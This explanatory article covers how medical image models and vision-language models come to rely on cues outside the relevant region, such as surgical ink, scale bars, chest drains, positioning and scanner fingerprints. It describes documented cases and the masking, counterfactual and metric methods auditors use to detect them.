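# Auditing medical image models and vision-language models for reliance on evidence outside the relevant region

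## What it means for a model to decide on evidence outside the relevant region

A medical image model takes a radiograph, a scan or a photograph of the skin or retina and returns an answer, such as whether pneumonia is present. Developers train the model on thousands of images with known answers, then score it on images they held back. A high score shows that the answers are mostly right, but not what in the image produced them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) recounts cases in which models relied on surgical skin markings, chest drains and lettering. An audit for this kind of reliance tries to establish what an answer depends on, usually by changing something in the image and running the model again.

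In an invented example, a hospital trains a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Nearly every X-ray carries a side marker, a small L or R that identifies the left or right side of the body. Radiographers either place a radiopaque letter (one that blocks X-rays) in the beam before the exposure or add a digital letter afterwards, and the choice tends to depend on the circumstances. *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use* (Chung, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) checked 421 radiographs from one children's imaging department. It found that 23.5% of those taken inside the department met the standard of a correct radiopaque marker, compared with none of the 56 taken with a portable machine.

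Portable X-ray machines are used for patients who are too ill to travel. Suppose that at one hospital every portable X-ray has a digital letter, every other X-ray has a radiopaque one, and most pneumonia patients are X-rayed in bed with a portable machine. A model that answers "pneumonia" whenever the letter is digital will be right most of the time without using the lungs. It will be similarly accurate on new X-rays from the same hospital, but at a hospital that uses digital letters on every X-ray, it will diagnose pneumonia in every patient.

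### From image to answer

A classifier works in two steps. An encoder, a multi-layer neural network, turns the image's pixels into a list of numbers *z* that summarises the picture. A final layer then multiplies each number by a learned weight *w*, adds the products to a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability: *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*z* + *b*)). A threshold, often 0.5, converts the probability into yes or no. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) uses as a reference a chest X-ray classifier whose encoder divides a 518 by 518 pixel image into a 37 by 37 grid of patches and returns 768 numbers. The final layer has a separate set of weights for each finding. Pixels from the lung and pixels from the side marker all contribute to the same 768 numbers, and the calculation does not separate them.

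A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. It joins an image encoder to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. One example is MedGemma, a family of medical models that Google Research and Google DeepMind describe in their *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) reports that the 4-billion-parameter version receives an image at 896 by 896 pixels, which the encoder converts into 256 "image tokens". These are vectors that the language model processes alongside the tokens of the question before writing its answer one token at a time. A VLM can therefore base its answer on the image, the wording of the question, or both.

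Training adjusts the weights of either kind of model to reduce its error on examples that give the right answer but not how to reach it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) lists reasons why a model often relies on an unintended feature: the feature may be simpler to learn than the real sign, and it may be less noisy. For example, a printed letter looks much the same on every X-ray, while the appearance of early pneumonia varies. Very large models can also memorise the few training images on which the letter misleads, so they can reduce their training error without learning anything about lungs.

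### The basic terms

The relevant region is the part of an image that a competent clinician would use to answer the question asked, marked with an outline or a box. It depends on the question as much as on the image. On the same chest X-ray, it is a patch of lung if the question concerns pneumonia and the outline of the heart if the question concerns an enlarged heart. In an example from Steinmann and colleagues that uses photographs of birds, the lake in the background is irrelevant to telling waterbirds from landbirds by their build, but it is the relevant region for sorting them by habitat.

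An outside cue is a feature outside the relevant region that changes the model's answer. A shortcut is a feature, anywhere in the image, that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not a sign of the disease. Steinmann and colleagues instead reserve "shortcut" for a feature that a model relies on, and use "spurious correlation" when the pattern only exists in the data. The presence of a shortcut in the data and a model's reliance on it need separate evidence, because a dataset can contain many shortcuts that a particular model does not use.

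Evidence is decisive if removing or altering it, with everything else held fixed, changes the model's answer. In the invented hospital, the digital letter is decisive if replacing it with a radiopaque one changes the answer from "pneumonia" to "no pneumonia". A change that lowers the model's probability of pneumonia from 0.97 to 0.55 leaves the answer the same, so a feature can strongly affect the probability without being decisive. If the letter and the lung are each enough to produce the answer "pneumonia", neither is decisive alone, because removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. Removing both would change it, so an auditor who alters one feature at a time will miss that the pair is decisive.

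### Four models with one score

Four hypothetical VLMs answer the same five questions about five patients. The region model uses the part of the image that shows the finding. The marker model answers Yes when the side marker is digital. The wording model has learned that effusion (fluid around the lung) and pneumonia are common in X-ray reports and that fractures are rare, and it answers accordingly. The constant model always answers Yes.

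| Patient | Finding asked about | Side marker | Correct answer | Region model | Marker model | Wording model | Constant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Effusion | Digital | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Pneumonia | Radiopaque | Yes | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Effusion | Digital | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Rib fracture | Digital | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes |
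| 5 | Rib fracture | Radiopaque | No | No | No | No | Yes (wrong) |
| Accuracy | | | | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Accuracy counts right answers and discards how each model reached them, so the four are level. More patients of the same kind would not help, since the habits that earned each model its 80% would go on earning it. Changing the input does separate them. Take patient 1, who has an effusion and no fracture, and alter one thing at a time:

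| What the auditor changes for patient 1 | Region model | Marker model | Wording model | Constant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| X-ray of a patient without effusion, marker still digital | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same X-ray, radiopaque marker instead of digital | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same X-ray, question about a rib fracture | No | Yes | No | Yes |

No two columns match. The changes to the image identify the region model and the marker model, and the changed question distinguishes the wording model from the constant model.

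Real audits are less clear-cut than the table. An auditor who substitutes another patient's X-ray usually changes the marker, the devices and the camera angle along with the disease. Lotfinia and colleagues point out that if the model's answer changes to match the new label, any of these differences may be the cause. The swap is therefore good evidence that the model uses the image, but weak evidence that it uses the relevant region. A single changed answer also proves little, because a model close to its decision threshold may flip after any disturbance. Real models also combine evidence from inside and outside the relevant region. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) shows a classifier for enlarged hearts that used both the heart and the patient's pacemaker.

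Some real systems resemble the wording model and the constant model. Lotfinia and colleagues found a medical VLM that answered Yes to every question, and Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, found that models could answer many medical image questions correctly without the image. Auditors measure how well questions can be answered from their wording alone with a text-only control, a model that receives the question without the image.

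*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary training allows such behaviour. For a question *Q*, image *V* and answer *A*, the lowest average loss a model can reach with the image is H(*A* | *Q*, *V*), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question and image are known. Without the image, it is H(*A* | *Q*). The difference is the conditional mutual information I(*A*; *V* | *Q*), which measures how much information the image adds about the answer beyond what the question provides.

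That gap cannot exceed H(*A* | *Q*), so it is small when the question's wording nearly determines the answer. If the answer to 95 in 100 fracture questions is No, ignoring the image raises the loss by at most 0.29 bits per fracture question, compared with up to 1 bit if the answers were evenly split. Training then only weakly favors a model that uses the image over one that does not, and more data with the same mix of answers does not change the gap. Ahmed and colleagues therefore define a model's grounding as how much its answer probabilities change when the image is swapped and the question stays the same, so grounding is zero exactly when the image does not affect those probabilities.

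### Measures of performance

Some measures are better than accuracy and catch part of the problem. For example, a classifier might score ten X-rays, two from patients with pneumonia and eight from patients without. It gives the two diseased cases probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, one healthy case 0.6, and the other seven 0.3 or less. With a threshold of 0.5, it finds one of the two diseased cases and wrongly flags one healthy case.

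Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier labels positive, here 1 of 2, or 50%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it labels negative, here 7 of 8, or 87.5%. Accuracy is 8 of 10, or 80%. A model that answers No to every image also scores 80%, which is why Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, warn against accuracy when one class is much larger than the other. Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, is 69% for the classifier and 50% for any model that gives every image the same answer, whether Yes or No.

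AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The ten X-rays form 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of one diseased and one healthy case. The diseased case that scored 0.9 ranks above all eight healthy cases, and the one that scored 0.4 ranks above seven, so 15 of the 16 pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.94. The classifier ranks the cases well but misses one of the two diseased cases at its threshold, so AUC and threshold-based measures can give quite different impressions of the same model.

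Balanced accuracy exposes the constant model, which drops to 50% on the five patients above. The other three models tie again at 87.5%. The wording model would also drop to 50% if the test asked each question equally often about patients with and without the finding, because it gives the same answer for both groups. No such change to the metric or the questions exposes the marker model, because the letter still predicts the disease as long as the test images come from the hospital that supplied the training images. Its sensitivity, specificity and AUC therefore all stay high.

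### Outside evidence and wrong evidence

Relying on a cue outside the relevant region is not always a fault. The field's vocabulary can make it seem like one, because "spurious" covers several complaints. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) distinguishes four in the research literature: the feature is irrelevant to the task, it will not generalise to new data, a human would not use it, or using it does harm. The feature's position in the image is not enough to establish any of these.

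Some evidence outside the region is medically valid. If the question is whether hazy lungs contain fluid and the auditor has outlined the lungs, an enlarged heart lies outside the outline but still makes fluid from heart failure more likely. The outline may also exclude some or all of the finding. Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident to diagnose chest X-rays with the lungs blanked out. The resident still recognised one enlarged heart because the heart remained visible. Part of an effusion can also remain visible, because the fluid collects in the space around the lung. If a disease affects both lungs, or a radiologist has drawn several boxes for one finding, hiding a single box leaves real evidence elsewhere. A model that keeps its answer when the region is hidden may therefore be using evidence that a doctor would also use.

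Shortcuts inside the region are harder to notice. A chest drain, which treats a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), runs through the space where the air collects. A model that responds to the drain will find patients whom doctors have already treated and may miss those who still need help. When checking for glaucoma, ophthalmologists compare the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the cup at its centre. The size of the disc alone does not indicate the disease, but Sourget and colleagues found that its apparent size affected their glaucoma classifiers. A heat map centred on the disc would not have revealed this problem.

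Other shortcuts are spread across the whole image. Scanners and their settings leave faint noise both inside and outside the relevant region, which a human reader would not see and a box cannot isolate. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts among the common sources of shortcuts, along with acquisition protocols, hospital workflows and imbalances in patient demographics.

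Where a shortcut comes from also affects how an auditor might find it. Steinmann and colleagues separate correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. The rule that digital letters mean pneumonia is of the second kind. It comes from one hospital's routine, so it should fail visibly at other hospitals. Pacemakers and enlarged hearts, however, may well occur together in many hospitals, although one does not cause the other. A model that relies on the pacemaker could therefore score well at every hospital and still miss an enlarged heart in a patient without a pacemaker.

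## Documented cases and how each was found

Most documented shortcuts are by-products of routine medical care. A doctor draws on a mole because it looks suspicious, puts a drain beside a collapsed lung, or orders a bedside X-ray because the patient cannot stand, and that decision leaves a trace in the image. Some traces are distinct objects, such as pen marks or drains, while others are spread across the whole image and cannot be outlined.

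### Objects and text

Dermatologists photograph moles through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier, and surgeons often mark suspicious moles with gentian violet, a purple ink. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested how the ink affected a melanoma classifier trained on more than 120,000 images and already approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink and ran all the photographs through the classifier. They also cropped the ink out of images by hand, leaving the mole.

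| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped to the mole | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The classifier labeled 90 of the 107 benign moles as benign without the ink and only 49 with it. Ink raised the melanoma scores, so many benign moles crossed the threshold. The AUC fell much less than the specificity because most melanomas still scored higher than most benign moles.

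The researchers compared each mole with itself, so differences between patients cannot explain the drop. Small differences in framing between two photographs of the same mole are unlikely to have turned a net 41 benign moles into false alarms. Heat maps also linked the ink to the false positives. The researchers suggest that ink was more common on melanomas than on benign moles in the training data. This is a plausible explanation for the reliance on ink that the experiment demonstrates, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

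The classifier did better on the cropped images than on the photographs that never had ink, so removing ink cannot be the whole reason for the improvement. Cropping also removes the surrounding skin and anything else in the frame, and it may change the mole's size in the model's input, any of which could have helped.

Rulers raise the same problem. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* retells a well-known story about a skin cancer network that responded to the ruler doctors include in photographs for scale. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of scale bars directly in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*. They used Moleanalyzer-pro, a classifier trained on more than 150,000 images that the German company FotoFinder already sold. They digitally added scale bars from different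 manufacturers to images of 130 moles, again 107 benign and 23 malignant. Six sets with bars and one without made 910 images.

Specificity was 87.9% without a scale bar. Four of the six scale bar designs reduced it to between 0% and 43.9%, and at 0% the classifier called every benign mole a melanoma. Sensitivity did not change significantly with any design. Because the effect depends on the design, an auditor who had tried only one of the two less harmful designs might have cleared the product.

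Only two of the bars significantly lowered the AUC, to 0.520 and 0.848. At least two designs therefore cut specificity by half or more without a significant fall in AUC, and a validation report that gave only the AUC could have left this out. However, the test included only 23 melanomas, so a nonsignificant change may still be real. Pasting a bar into a digital copy, unlike taking a second photograph, leaves the rest of the image unchanged, but the pasted bar may look slightly different from one recorded by the camera.

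In both skin experiments the researchers suspected a cue and then tested it, but the chest drain was discovered from a model's mistakes. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a public reproduction of a well-known research model, trained on ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed examples of its false positives and false negatives and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain.

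The radiologist then labelled each pneumothorax in the test set as drained or undrained. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Positive predictive value, the share of positive answers that are correct, was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without, although it also depends on how common the disease is in each group. Because four in five pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected patients already treated. It overstated the model's performance on untreated pneumothorax, which can be fatal.

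Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this *hidden stratification*, meaning that a single label, such as "pneumothorax", covers groups of patients on whom the model performs very differently. They also tried to find these groups automatically by clustering the test images according to the numbers the network computes just before its final layer, then comparing the clusters' error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in a high-error cluster and 84% of those in a low-error cluster, so a reviewer comparing the two would have had a good chance of noticing the drains.

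The same clustering technique failed on MURA, Stanford University's collection of bone and joint X-rays, where it did not reveal a subgroup the researchers already knew about. A research model detected abnormal images containing metal hardware with an AUC of 0.98, against 0.91 for abnormal images in general. But hardware appeared in similar shares of the high-error and low-error clusters (29% and 26%).

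Models might have a higher AUC on patients with chest drains because doctors drain the largest pneumothoraces, which are easier to see with or without the drain. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) recorded the size of the air gap and whether a drain was present in a test set from a Munich hospital. The set contained X-rays from 677 patients with air on only one side of the chest. The air gap was under 1 cm in 40% of the images with a drain and 41% of those without, and over 2 cm in 28% and 32% respectively. Sizes were therefore similar in both groups and, if anything, slightly larger in patients without drains.

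The models still did better when a tube was present. A prototype, called Algorithm 1 in the paper, had an AUC of 0.767 on pneumothoraces with tubes and 0.601 on those without, which is close to chance. The AUC also fell when more of the patients without pneumothorax had tubes. The hardest comparison was between patients with an untreated pneumothorax and patients who had a tube but no pneumothorax. In some such subgroups, the established algorithms could not tell the two groups apart.

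*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports higher model confidence in pneumothorax whenever a drain was present. This held in two public datasets, in men and women, and in patients with and without the disease. The result in patients without pneumothorax is particularly informative because a larger or clearer pocket of air cannot explain the higher confidence. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* describes the same pattern in CheXNet, the model whose reproduction Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined. CheXNet performed poorly on pneumothoraces without drains and improved notably as the share with drains rose.

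Rueckel and colleagues, some of whom worked for the manufacturer Siemens Healthineers, found the bias while the prototypes were still in development and could try to reduce it. For Algorithm 2, experts checked outlines of the pneumothorax in every positive training image, so that the model learned where the disease was as well as whether it was present. The AUC rose to 0.892 with tubes and 0.831 without, narrowing the gap from 0.166 to 0.061. The outlines may not explain all of the improvement, since Algorithm 2 also trained on images from more hospitals, including a small share from the hospital that supplied the test images.

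Unlike drains, the printed labels on bone X-rays have no connection with the disease. They identify the radiographer or the side of the body. Paul Yi of the University of Maryland and his collaborators studied these labels in 40,561 arm and wrist X-rays from MURA. According to Physics World, they trained one network on the original images, another on images with a black box over each label, and a third on the labels alone. A radiologist then inspected 500 heat maps for each network.

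For the network trained on the original images, 89% of the maps emphasised the labels. For the network trained on images with the labels covered, 91% emphasised anatomy such as bones. The labels-only network reached an AUC of 0.638, so the labels carried some information about which images were abnormal.

The labels attracted 89% of the heat maps but seem to have determined far fewer of the answers. With an AUC of 0.638, they do not contain enough information for a network that relied on them for nine answers in ten to reach the original network's 0.844. Covering the labels and retraining raised the AUC only slightly, to 0.857. The experiment cannot settle how much the original network depended on the labels, because the researchers trained a new network on the covered images instead of running the original network on them.

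### Borders and positioning

Within a year of the first COVID-19 cases, researchers had built thousands of systems to find the disease on chest X-rays and CT scans. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington suspected that the systems' high scores came from differences between datasets, and they published an audit in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. It is one of the most thorough in the field because they used several methods that made up for one another's weaknesses.

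The team first needed a model to audit. Research groups had mostly published instructions for building their models, not the models themselves, and the same instructions can produce different models because training involves chance. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team designed a model representative of dozens of studies and varied it to produce hundreds of models. Performance changed little with the architecture but a lot with the data.

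The team used two datasets. One combined COVID-19 X-rays from a public collection on GitHub with X-rays of other patients from the US National Institutes of Health. The other took X-rays of both groups from the Valencia region of Spain, but from separate collections. In both datasets, the X-rays with COVID-19 and those without came from different collections, so a model could use any difference between the collections as a shortcut. The GitHub images were especially varied because many came from published articles.

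Held-out images from the same dataset would share any such shortcut, so the team also tested each model on the dataset it had not trained on. Performance fell by half, according to the university's own account (Allen School, 2021). This was strong evidence that the models would not be useful elsewhere, but the test did not identify which cue they relied on, because images from a new source differ in many ways.

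The auditors used attribution maps, which are heat maps that score how much each part of an image contributed to an output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, the relevant region, but others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. The maps could support only a hypothesis about what the model uses, so the auditors then changed the images.

Researchers trained generative networks to make X-rays without COVID-19 resemble X-rays with it, and the reverse. When they gave the altered X-rays to the COVID-19 classifiers under audit, the answers typically switched to the opposite class. The generated changes therefore included features that the classifiers used. But a generative network can change the lungs, text and borders at the same time, so a switched answer does not show which of these changes mattered.

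The auditors edited X-rays by hand to narrow down what the classifiers relied on. They took pairs of X-rays, one with COVID-19 and one without, and swapped the written markers between them, which shifted the classifiers' outputs. Because pasting any patch into an X-ray leaves an unnatural edge that might itself affect a classifier, they also swapped randomly chosen patches for comparison. Swapping the markers shifted the outputs more than swapping random patches did.

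They also shifted the collarbones in the images, and this too changed the model's output. Collarbones are normal anatomy and don't indicate COVID-19, but their position in the frame varies with the patient's posture and the direction of the beam, and so with whether the patient was well enough to stand. This cue is harder to notice than a letter because it isn't a foreign object, and blacking out all text would not remove it.

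The audited models were research reproductions, not products in use at hospitals. DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every institution in a study contribute X-rays both with and without the disease, so that a model cannot infer the diagnosis from the institution. They also advised researchers to consult clinicians about possible confounders and to audit models before applying them elsewhere.

Skin photographs also have border cues. The *DermArtifactDB* dataset labels artefacts in public dermoscopic images, including dark corners from the dermatoscope's round lens and the bright rim that contact gel can leave. Its other categories are hair, gel bubbles, ruler markings, ink and adhesive patches. An auditor can use these labels to check whether an artefact is more common among melanomas, but not whether a given classifier responds to it.

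### Cues with no location

A scanner can leave a mark across the whole image, whereas letters, drains and collarbones each occupy one part of it. In an early case involving pneumonia models and three hospital systems, the model could identify where an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals, so using the source could improve the model's predictions.

Information about patients can also be spread across an image. Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists do not know how to do. The AUCs were 0.91 to 0.99 on images from outside sources. The networks kept much of this ability after filtering had made the images unrecognisable to people, and the researchers could not trace it to a particular part of the body. In 2024 a team at Dartmouth trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether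 patients avoided refried beans or beer, with AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. A knee does not show whether someone avoids beans, and the team linked the result to confounders such as the clinic that took the X-ray, which can correlate with what its patients eat.

Neither result shows that a network trained to detect disease uses this information. Showing that requires a further experiment, such as the one in a study of photoacoustic imaging.

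Photoacoustic imaging sends pulses of laser light into tissue and records the ultrasound that the tissue emits as it absorbs them. How strongly blood absorbs each wavelength depends on how much oxygen it carries, so the images can help doctors assess circulation. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) examined four machines of the same commercial model. Each had its own "fingerprint". The machines differed in sensor noise and in laser energy at each wavelength, and some sensors had broken or responded slightly too early.

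The researchers then cleaned the images, as a careful hospital might. They interpolated the readings of broken sensors, corrected the timing of the early ones, reduced the noise patterns, averaged over time and aligned the images by depth. They checked the result with a measure of statistical dependence that is zero when two things are unrelated. The dependence between the images and the machine fell from 0.440 to 0.189, while the dependence between the images and the patient's disease barely changed, from 0.045 to 0.043. By this measure, cleaning removed little of the medical information, but the images were still far more strongly related to the machine than to the disease.

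A network trained to identify the machine from the cleaned images had an AUC of 1.0. The team then removed everything above the skin and gave networks smaller and smaller pieces of the images. On squares of tissue 3 mm wide, about 1% of the original area, the AUC was still 0.98 when the images contained all wavelengths. With a single wavelength, it dropped to 0.89 on 6 mm squares and 0.74 on 3 mm squares. Much of the information that identifies the machine is therefore in how a spot's appearance differs between wavelengths, and almost any spot contains enough of it to identify the machine.

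To test whether a disease model would use the fingerprint, Bender and colleagues trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs. They varied the correlation φ between machine and disease in the training data, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 or −1 when the machine alone reveals whether a patient is ill. If each machine supplies half the patients and half of all patients are ill, a φ of −0.5 means that 75% of the patients on one machine are ill and 25% of those on the other. A model that only recognised the machine would then be right for 75% of patients, but for only 25% at a new hospital where the proportions were reversed.

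The networks behaved much as this arithmetic suggests. Those trained at φ = −0.5 did well on test data with the same correlation or a stronger one, and worse as the correlation weakened or reversed. They tended to predict "ill" for images from one machine and "healthy" for images from the other. Networks trained on data without the correlation performed consistently across the test sets. When the machine fully determined the label in training, sensitivity and specificity each differed by 100 percentage points between the machines, which means that the networks' predictions depended only on the machine.

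The researchers set the correlation themselves by choosing which patients went into each training set, so the study demonstrates a possible failure, not one that occurred at a clinic. Photoacoustic diagnosis is still an emerging field with small datasets. Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* that features related to the patient's sex, another diffuse cue in this field besides the machine, could serve as a shortcut.

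Cues like these are hard to detect with audits built around a region. If a model's answers stay the same when an auditor blanks out everything except the relevant region, that is evidence against reliance on a ruler or a printed label elsewhere in the image. But it doesn't rule out reliance on a fingerprint that fits into 3 mm of tissue, because the region contains the fingerprint too. A heat map centred on the diseased tissue is equally ambiguous, since the model may be using the tissue or the noise on top of it.

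The opposite test, hiding the region and keeping the rest, works better. If the model still answers correctly, as models have done on X-rays with the lungs blacked out, something outside the region must be informative. But the test cannot identify a cue spread across the image. Hiding one patch at a time cannot either, because if any patch is enough for the answer, the model can still use the others.

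Attribution maps revealed part of the problem in the photoacoustic study. As the correlation grew stronger, the maps shifted from the middle of the tissue towards the edges and the area above the skin, where the machines' noise is most visible. In the most extreme case, they traced an arc that matched a known noise pattern. But the auditors could interpret that arc because they had already studied the machines. Removing the area above the skin would also not have removed the machines' fingerprint.

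Dividing patients into groups by their records has a similar gap. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that such audits cannot detect signal differences that nobody recorded. Methods that flag unusual images tend to catch stark outliers and miss subtle changes in how a hospital takes its images. Clustering by a network's internal features, the approach that found the chest drains, may not separate images by scanner, because training encourages a network to discard variation that is irrelevant to its task. This concern applies most to scanner differences that only degrade the image. When the scanner predicts the label, training encourages the network to keep that information, as happened with the photoacoustic networks.

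### The cases by method and stage of discovery

| Cue and task | Where the cue lay | What exposed it | Size of the effect | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical ink, melanoma | Skin around the mole | Photographs of the same moles with and without ink | Specificity 84.1% without ink, 45.8% with it | On the European market |
| Scale bars, melanoma | Elsewhere in the photograph | Digital bars added to the same images | Specificity 87.9% without bars, 0–43.9% with four of six designs | On the market |
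| Chest drains, pneumothorax | In the chest, partly inside the relevant region | A radiologist's review of the model's errors | AUC 0.94 with a drain, 0.77 without | Research model |
| Chest tubes, pneumothorax | In the chest, partly inside the relevant region | Comparison of patients with and without tubes | AUC 0.767 with a tube, 0.601 without (Algorithm 1) | Prototype in development |
| Printed labels, abnormal arm or wrist | Beside the bones | Heat maps and a network trained on labels alone | 89% of heat maps on labels; AUC 0.638 from labels alone | Research model |
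| Text, borders and posture, COVID-19 | Margins, corners and collarbones | A second dataset, attribution maps, generated images and edits by hand | Performance fell by half on the second dataset | Research reproductions |
| Race | No single place | Networks trained to predict race | AUC 0.91–0.99 | Research; use by a disease model not tested |
| Diet | No single place | Networks trained to predict diet | AUC 0.63 for beans, 0.73 for beer | Research; use by a disease model not tested |
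| Photoacoustic machine, artery disease | Throughout the image | Networks trained to identify the machine, then disease networks trained at different correlations | AUC 1.0 for the machine, 0.98 from 3 mm squares | Research, with a correlation set by the researchers |

The effects are measured in different units, so they can't be ranked. A fall in specificity means a higher false positive rate at a product's own threshold, whereas an AUC for predicting race measures how well race can be predicted from the image.

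We also can't tell from these cases how common such reliance is, because they include only those that somebody looked for, found and published. Nobody knows how many models auditors examined without finding anything, or how many shortcuts they missed. A cue is also more likely to appear in the table if people can see it and already have a reason to distrust it, so ink and drains are more likely to be listed than scanner noise, which may be the more widespread problem.

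The documented cases are also skewed toward models and data that are easy to obtain. Most of the models came from research, where anyone can download the data and often the model, and the same datasets recur. ChestX-ray14 supplied training images for the model with the drain problem, for CheXNet and for Rueckel and colleagues' prototypes, as well as the American X-rays in the COVID-19 audit. The metal hardware and printed label cases both came from MURA images. Several of the cases therefore examine the same data, and the drain problem is well known partly because ChestX-ray14 is popular.

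Only the ink and scale-bar findings concern products on the market. Overlapping teams of dermatology researchers made both findings, testing 130 moles in each study and registering both studies under the same trial number. Neither investigation began with a hospital noticing false alarms. The shortage of market cases could mean that manufacturers remove most shortcuts before sale, as Rueckel and colleagues tried to do, or that few outsiders have the access and the motive to look. The published record is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. In both market cases, however, researchers found a large fault in an approved product with a fairly simple experiment.

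## Drawing the relevant region and finding suspect cues

The ink and scale-bar experiments were simple because the researchers already suspected a particular object. An auditor with an unfamiliar model must first work out what to test. The auditor therefore starts by outlining the relevant region in each test image and listing features that the model might be using as shortcuts. Later tests confirm or rule out each suspected shortcut by changing the image.

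### Drawing the region

Radiologists can draw a box around a finding or trace its outline. Boxes are quicker, so large collections tend to use them. In VinDr-CXR, a public set of 18,000 chest X-rays from two hospitals in Vietnam, three radiologists independently drew boxes on each of the 15,000 training images, and five reached a consensus on each of the 3,000 test images. Some findings fit badly in a box. A small pneumothorax, for example, is a thin crescent of air along the chest wall, and a box around it also includes healthy lung, ribs and often the chest drain. If hiding the area inside the box changes the model's answer, the auditor can't tell whether the model relied on the air or the drain.

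For questions about a whole organ, such as the size of the heart, a segmentation network trained on hand-drawn outlines can outline the organ by labeling every pixel as organ or background. Auditors can compare its outlines with a person's on a sample of images using the Dice score, 2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|), where *A* is the area inside the network's outline and *B* is the area inside the person's. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines.

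A lung outline can have a high Dice score and still leave out the disease. Pneumonia turns part of the lung white, and a network that has learned that lungs are dark may leave the white part out. If that part makes up 5% of the lung and the rest of the outline is perfect, the Dice score is 2 × 95 / (95 + 100), or 0.97, even though all of the disease lies outside the outline. The audit would then treat the correct evidence as an outside cue. To catch this error, auditors can calculate the score separately for patients with and without the disease, and check by eye any outline with a hole, a missing lung or an unusual area.

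The right margin around the finding depends on the question. A tight outline leaves the blurred edge of the disease visible, while a loose one takes in markers and tubes. Adding 20 pixels to each side of a 100 by 100 pixel box nearly doubles its area, so the control masks have to grow as well. The margin should be at least as wide as one of the model's patches, because an outline that cuts through a patch leaves the finding and its surroundings mixed in that patch. For Lotfinia and colleagues' chest X-ray classifier, that means at least 14 pixels. The auditor can then repeat the test with wider margins and report every result. If the conclusion changes between 14 and 42 pixels, something in the ring between them probably affects the model's output.

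When experts outline the same finding differently, how to combine their outlines depends on the test. To test whether a model can answer without the relevant region, the auditor should hide everything any expert marked. Otherwise, a correct answer might rest on evidence that one expert considered valid. To test whether the region alone is enough, the auditor should show only the part all the experts marked. If they disagree about whether the disease is present at all, combining outlines can't resolve the disagreement, and those images need a separate analysis.

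When a disease appears in several places, the auditor should treat them as one region and hide them all together. When a disease affects both lungs throughout, the relevant region covers most of the image, so hiding it mainly tests whether the model relies on the margins, the shoulders and the text. The auditor should finalize the outlines before anyone sees the model's answers, because it is easy to redraw a region until the model appears to use it.

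### What the records alone predict

Before examining any pixels, an auditor can measure how well metadata alone predicts the label by training a simple statistical model on it, such as logistic regression. The metadata typically includes age, sex and projection, which is the direction the X-ray beam crosses the body. In a posterior-anterior (PA) view, the beam enters through the back, usually with the patient standing. Patients in bed usually get an anterior-posterior (AP) view, in which the beam enters through the front. The model's AUC on held-out patients is the metadata baseline.

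Suppose a dataset has 400 AP views, 120 of them with pneumonia, and 600 PA views, 30 of them with pneumonia. AP views then make up 80% of the pneumonia cases and 33% of the healthy ones. A rule that ranks every AP view above every PA view has an AUC of 0.5 + (0.80 − 0.33) / 2, or about 0.74, without using the image. An image model with an AUC of 0.80 on the same patients improves on this rule by only about 0.06.

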